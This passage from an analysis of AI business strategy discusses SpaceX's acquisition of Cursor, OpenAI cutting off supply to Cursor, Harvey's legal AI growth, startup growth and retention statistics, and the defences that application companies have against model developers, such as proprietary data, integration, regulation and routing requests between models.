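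Fixing the price in dollars turned out well for SpaceX. Sacra calculates that $60 billion was 5% of SpaceX's value when the companies announced the option and about 2% by the time of the purchase. Cursor's run-rate revenue had also risen from $2.7 billion to $4 billion. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) put the price at 30 times run-rate revenue in the spring, apparently using an earlier figure of $2 billion, and Sacra later put it at 15 times. PitchBook was sceptical of the idea, and asked how much more money xAI would need to compete and whether SpaceX should spend it on rockets and satellites instead.

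Investor Tomasz Tunguz argued that an AI coding company needs compute, models and distribution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all three, whereas Cursor mainly had distribution (Tunguz). Cursor likewise wrote, when it announced the completed sale, that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that are cheaper to run.

After Cursor's sale to SpaceX, OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the last day and said it would not provide any new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company says it can't be confident that SpaceX will keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies have broken contracts before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026,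 and OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from it, according to Simplify's summary of a Wired report.

### Did Cursor need a larger owner?

Cursor could probably have survived on its own for some time. Its gross margin had just turned positive, its revenue was still growing fast, and investors were ready to invest $2 billion. Even SpaceX's alternative payment of $10 billion would have been five times that amount. Its founders may have sold simply because $60 billion was a very good offer.

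An independent Cursor could not have kept up with the frontier developers in training, however, since Anthropic spends $2 billion on compute in less than three weeks. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that secured chip capacity now determines who can compete at the frontier. On that view, Cursor would have remained a company that improves other people's models, though that might still have been a decent business. The Next Web reports that some large companies use open-source coding tools that send each job to a cheaper model, with claimed savings of up to 97%. If such tools work well, they help anyone who can pick the cheapest model, but they also make it easier to do without Cursor.

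The case fits Casado's conjecture only in part. Claude Code took the lead from Cursor, yet Cursor's run-rate revenue grew from $1 billion to $4 billion in the seven months after November 2025. A supplier can take a growing share of a market without reducing its customer's revenue if the market grows fast enough. The company that absorbed Cursor was a developer that had fallen behind and needed a product people already used.

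Cursor is also an unusual application company, because programming is the market that model developers want most. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and corporate legal departments, is further from their main business. It started in 2022 on OpenAI's models, with money from OpenAI's startup fund. In May 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google, after seven general models beat its original system on Harvey's own test of legal work. This supports Casado's view that general models overtake specialised systems. But Harvey could switch to the better models, and its run-rate revenue passed $100 million that August and reached about $190 million by the end of the year.

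The developers have since moved into legal work too. When Anthropic released a set of legal tools in February 2026, shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters and RELX fell by more than 10% in a day. Investors valued Harvey at $11 billion the following month, so they evidently thought it less exposed than the publishers. Harvey does not publish its margins, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its revenue goes to its suppliers.

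### Fast growth and what is left of it

Application companies other than Cursor and Harvey have also grown quickly. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Stripe, which processes payments for many startups, had compared its top 100 AI companies with leading online software companies of an earlier generation. The median AI company took 11 months from its first sale to reach $1 million in annualised revenue, compared with 15 months for the software companies. AI companies that had passed $30 million reached that level in 20 months, five times as fast as the earlier companies.

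The figures for $1 million and $30 million describe different groups of companies, so the nine-month difference between them is not the time a leading AI company takes to grow from one to the other. Only some of the 100 had reached $30 million, and those were the fastest. Stripe reported in its annual letter a few months later that its top 100 AI companies took 24 months to reach $5 million, which is longer than the fastest ones had needed to reach $30 million.

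Picking the top 100 also distorts the comparison between generations. If 10,000 AI startups used Stripe and only 2,000 software startups had done so in the earlier period (both numbers invented), the AI list would contain the best 1% and the software list the best 5%. The AI list would show faster growth even if the typical startup had not changed. Wang's story about a company she did not name, which earned tens of millions of dollars within weeks of launching, has the same weakness. The data show that very fast growth is possible, but not how likely it is for a typical startup.

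The fastest-growing startups also keep less of each dollar of revenue as gross profit. In *The State of AI 2025*, the venture firm Bessemer divided successful AI startups into two groups. One averaged $125 million of annualised revenue in its second year at a gross margin of about 25%, and the other reached about $12 million at about 60%. The faster-growing group had ten times the revenue but only about four times the gross profit. Bessemer chose these startups because they had done well, so even the 25% margin is an average for successful companies.

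Customers of AI products leave more readily than customers of ordinary software. ChartMogul, a company that analyses subscription data, found in 2025 that the median AI-native company kept 40% of its recurring revenue from one year to the next, not counting extra spending by the customers who stayed. At that rate, a company with $10 million of recurring revenue needs $6 million of new sales or upgrades each year to keep its revenue level. Retention was about 70% for products that cost more than $250 a month and 23% for those under $50, so cheap tools for individuals accounted for much of the loss. People who try a new tool out of curiosity often cancel it, regardless of who made the underlying model.

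Casado has seen the opposite with models. In the interview that The AI Corner summarised, he said that companies rarely switch, partly because of prepaid credits. The newsletter adds that companies have also built their software around one supplier. This makes a developer's revenue safer, but an application company that pays for the ability to switch may seldom use it.

### Startups that need very little money

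Models that cost billions to train let other companies start with almost nothing. Maor Shlomo, for example, started Base44, a tool that builds apps from a written description, alone and without venture capital. Wix, a website-building company, bought it for $80 million in cash in June 2025, when Base44 was about six months old and had eight employees and 250,000 users. It had made a profit of $189,000 in May after paying for its tokens.

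Base44 was the opposite of a neolab. It paid by the token to use models that other companies had trained, so most of its costs came when somebody used its product. It was probably among the software companies that needed the least capital per dollar of revenue to sell for that much. But it is one successful case, and many others have built similar tools because they are easy to build.

Alessio Fanelli, one of the hosts of Latent Space, suggested that startups might accordingly raise either $100,000 to spend on inference or $100 million to train a model, and that the $8 million early round would disappear. The figures for 2026 don't show this yet, since small rounds still attract about as much money as before. But if a founder can test a product for $100,000, investors can fund application companies in smaller stages than ever, while they fund neolabs up front.

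### Ordinary software and other defences

Casado said investors were neglecting traditional software companies that make databases, monitoring systems and similar tools. These companies may use AI, but their business isn't selling tokens. He said good ones struggle to get investors' attention because many investors want revenue to go from zero to $100 million in a year. He called that silly, since anyone would rather own a company growing fivefold in a large market than shares that return 7%. His comparison confuses a company's growth with an investor's return, which also depends on the price paid. His point holds if neglect has made these companies cheap. He said his own investors want their money to triple over the life of a fund, which is less than 12% a year over ten years.

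Such companies have protections that a bigger training budget does not remove, though none of them is complete.

Private data helps protect a company from model developers if the company gathers it by running its product. Cursor had a record of how programmers edit and accept code, which Sacra considers a large part of what xAI wanted. Data that belongs to customers protects a company much less, because a law firm, for example, can give its files to Harvey this year and to Anthropic the next.

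Integration protects a product that many other systems rely on. A company that replaces its payroll software has to connect the new software to its bank, its accounts and the tax authorities, and check that everybody still gets paid. AI agents can write the connecting code cheaply, which weakens this defence, but somebody still has to test the result and risk a missed payday.

Meeting regulations and earning trust take longer. A hospital may need evidence from patients before it uses a diagnostic tool, and a developer cannot shorten a clinical trial by buying more chips. A bank may want a supplier that has years of reliable service and will accept liability for mistakes. A rich developer can run trials too, however, so a specialist has a head start but not permanent protection from rivals.

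An application company's freedom to switch models is the defence that a model developer finds hardest to copy, because the developer wants customers to use its own models. If an application company sends 80% of its requests to a model that costs a tenth as much as the best one, its token bill falls by 72%. Casado considers this kind of routing practical today, whereas choosing the model that will best answer each question may require a model as capable as the best of them. The saving lasts only while several developers compete and are willing to sell. An application company can make the saving more likely to last by signing contracts with more than one developer and keeping an open-weight model ready, since no supplier can withdraw a model already on the company's own machines.
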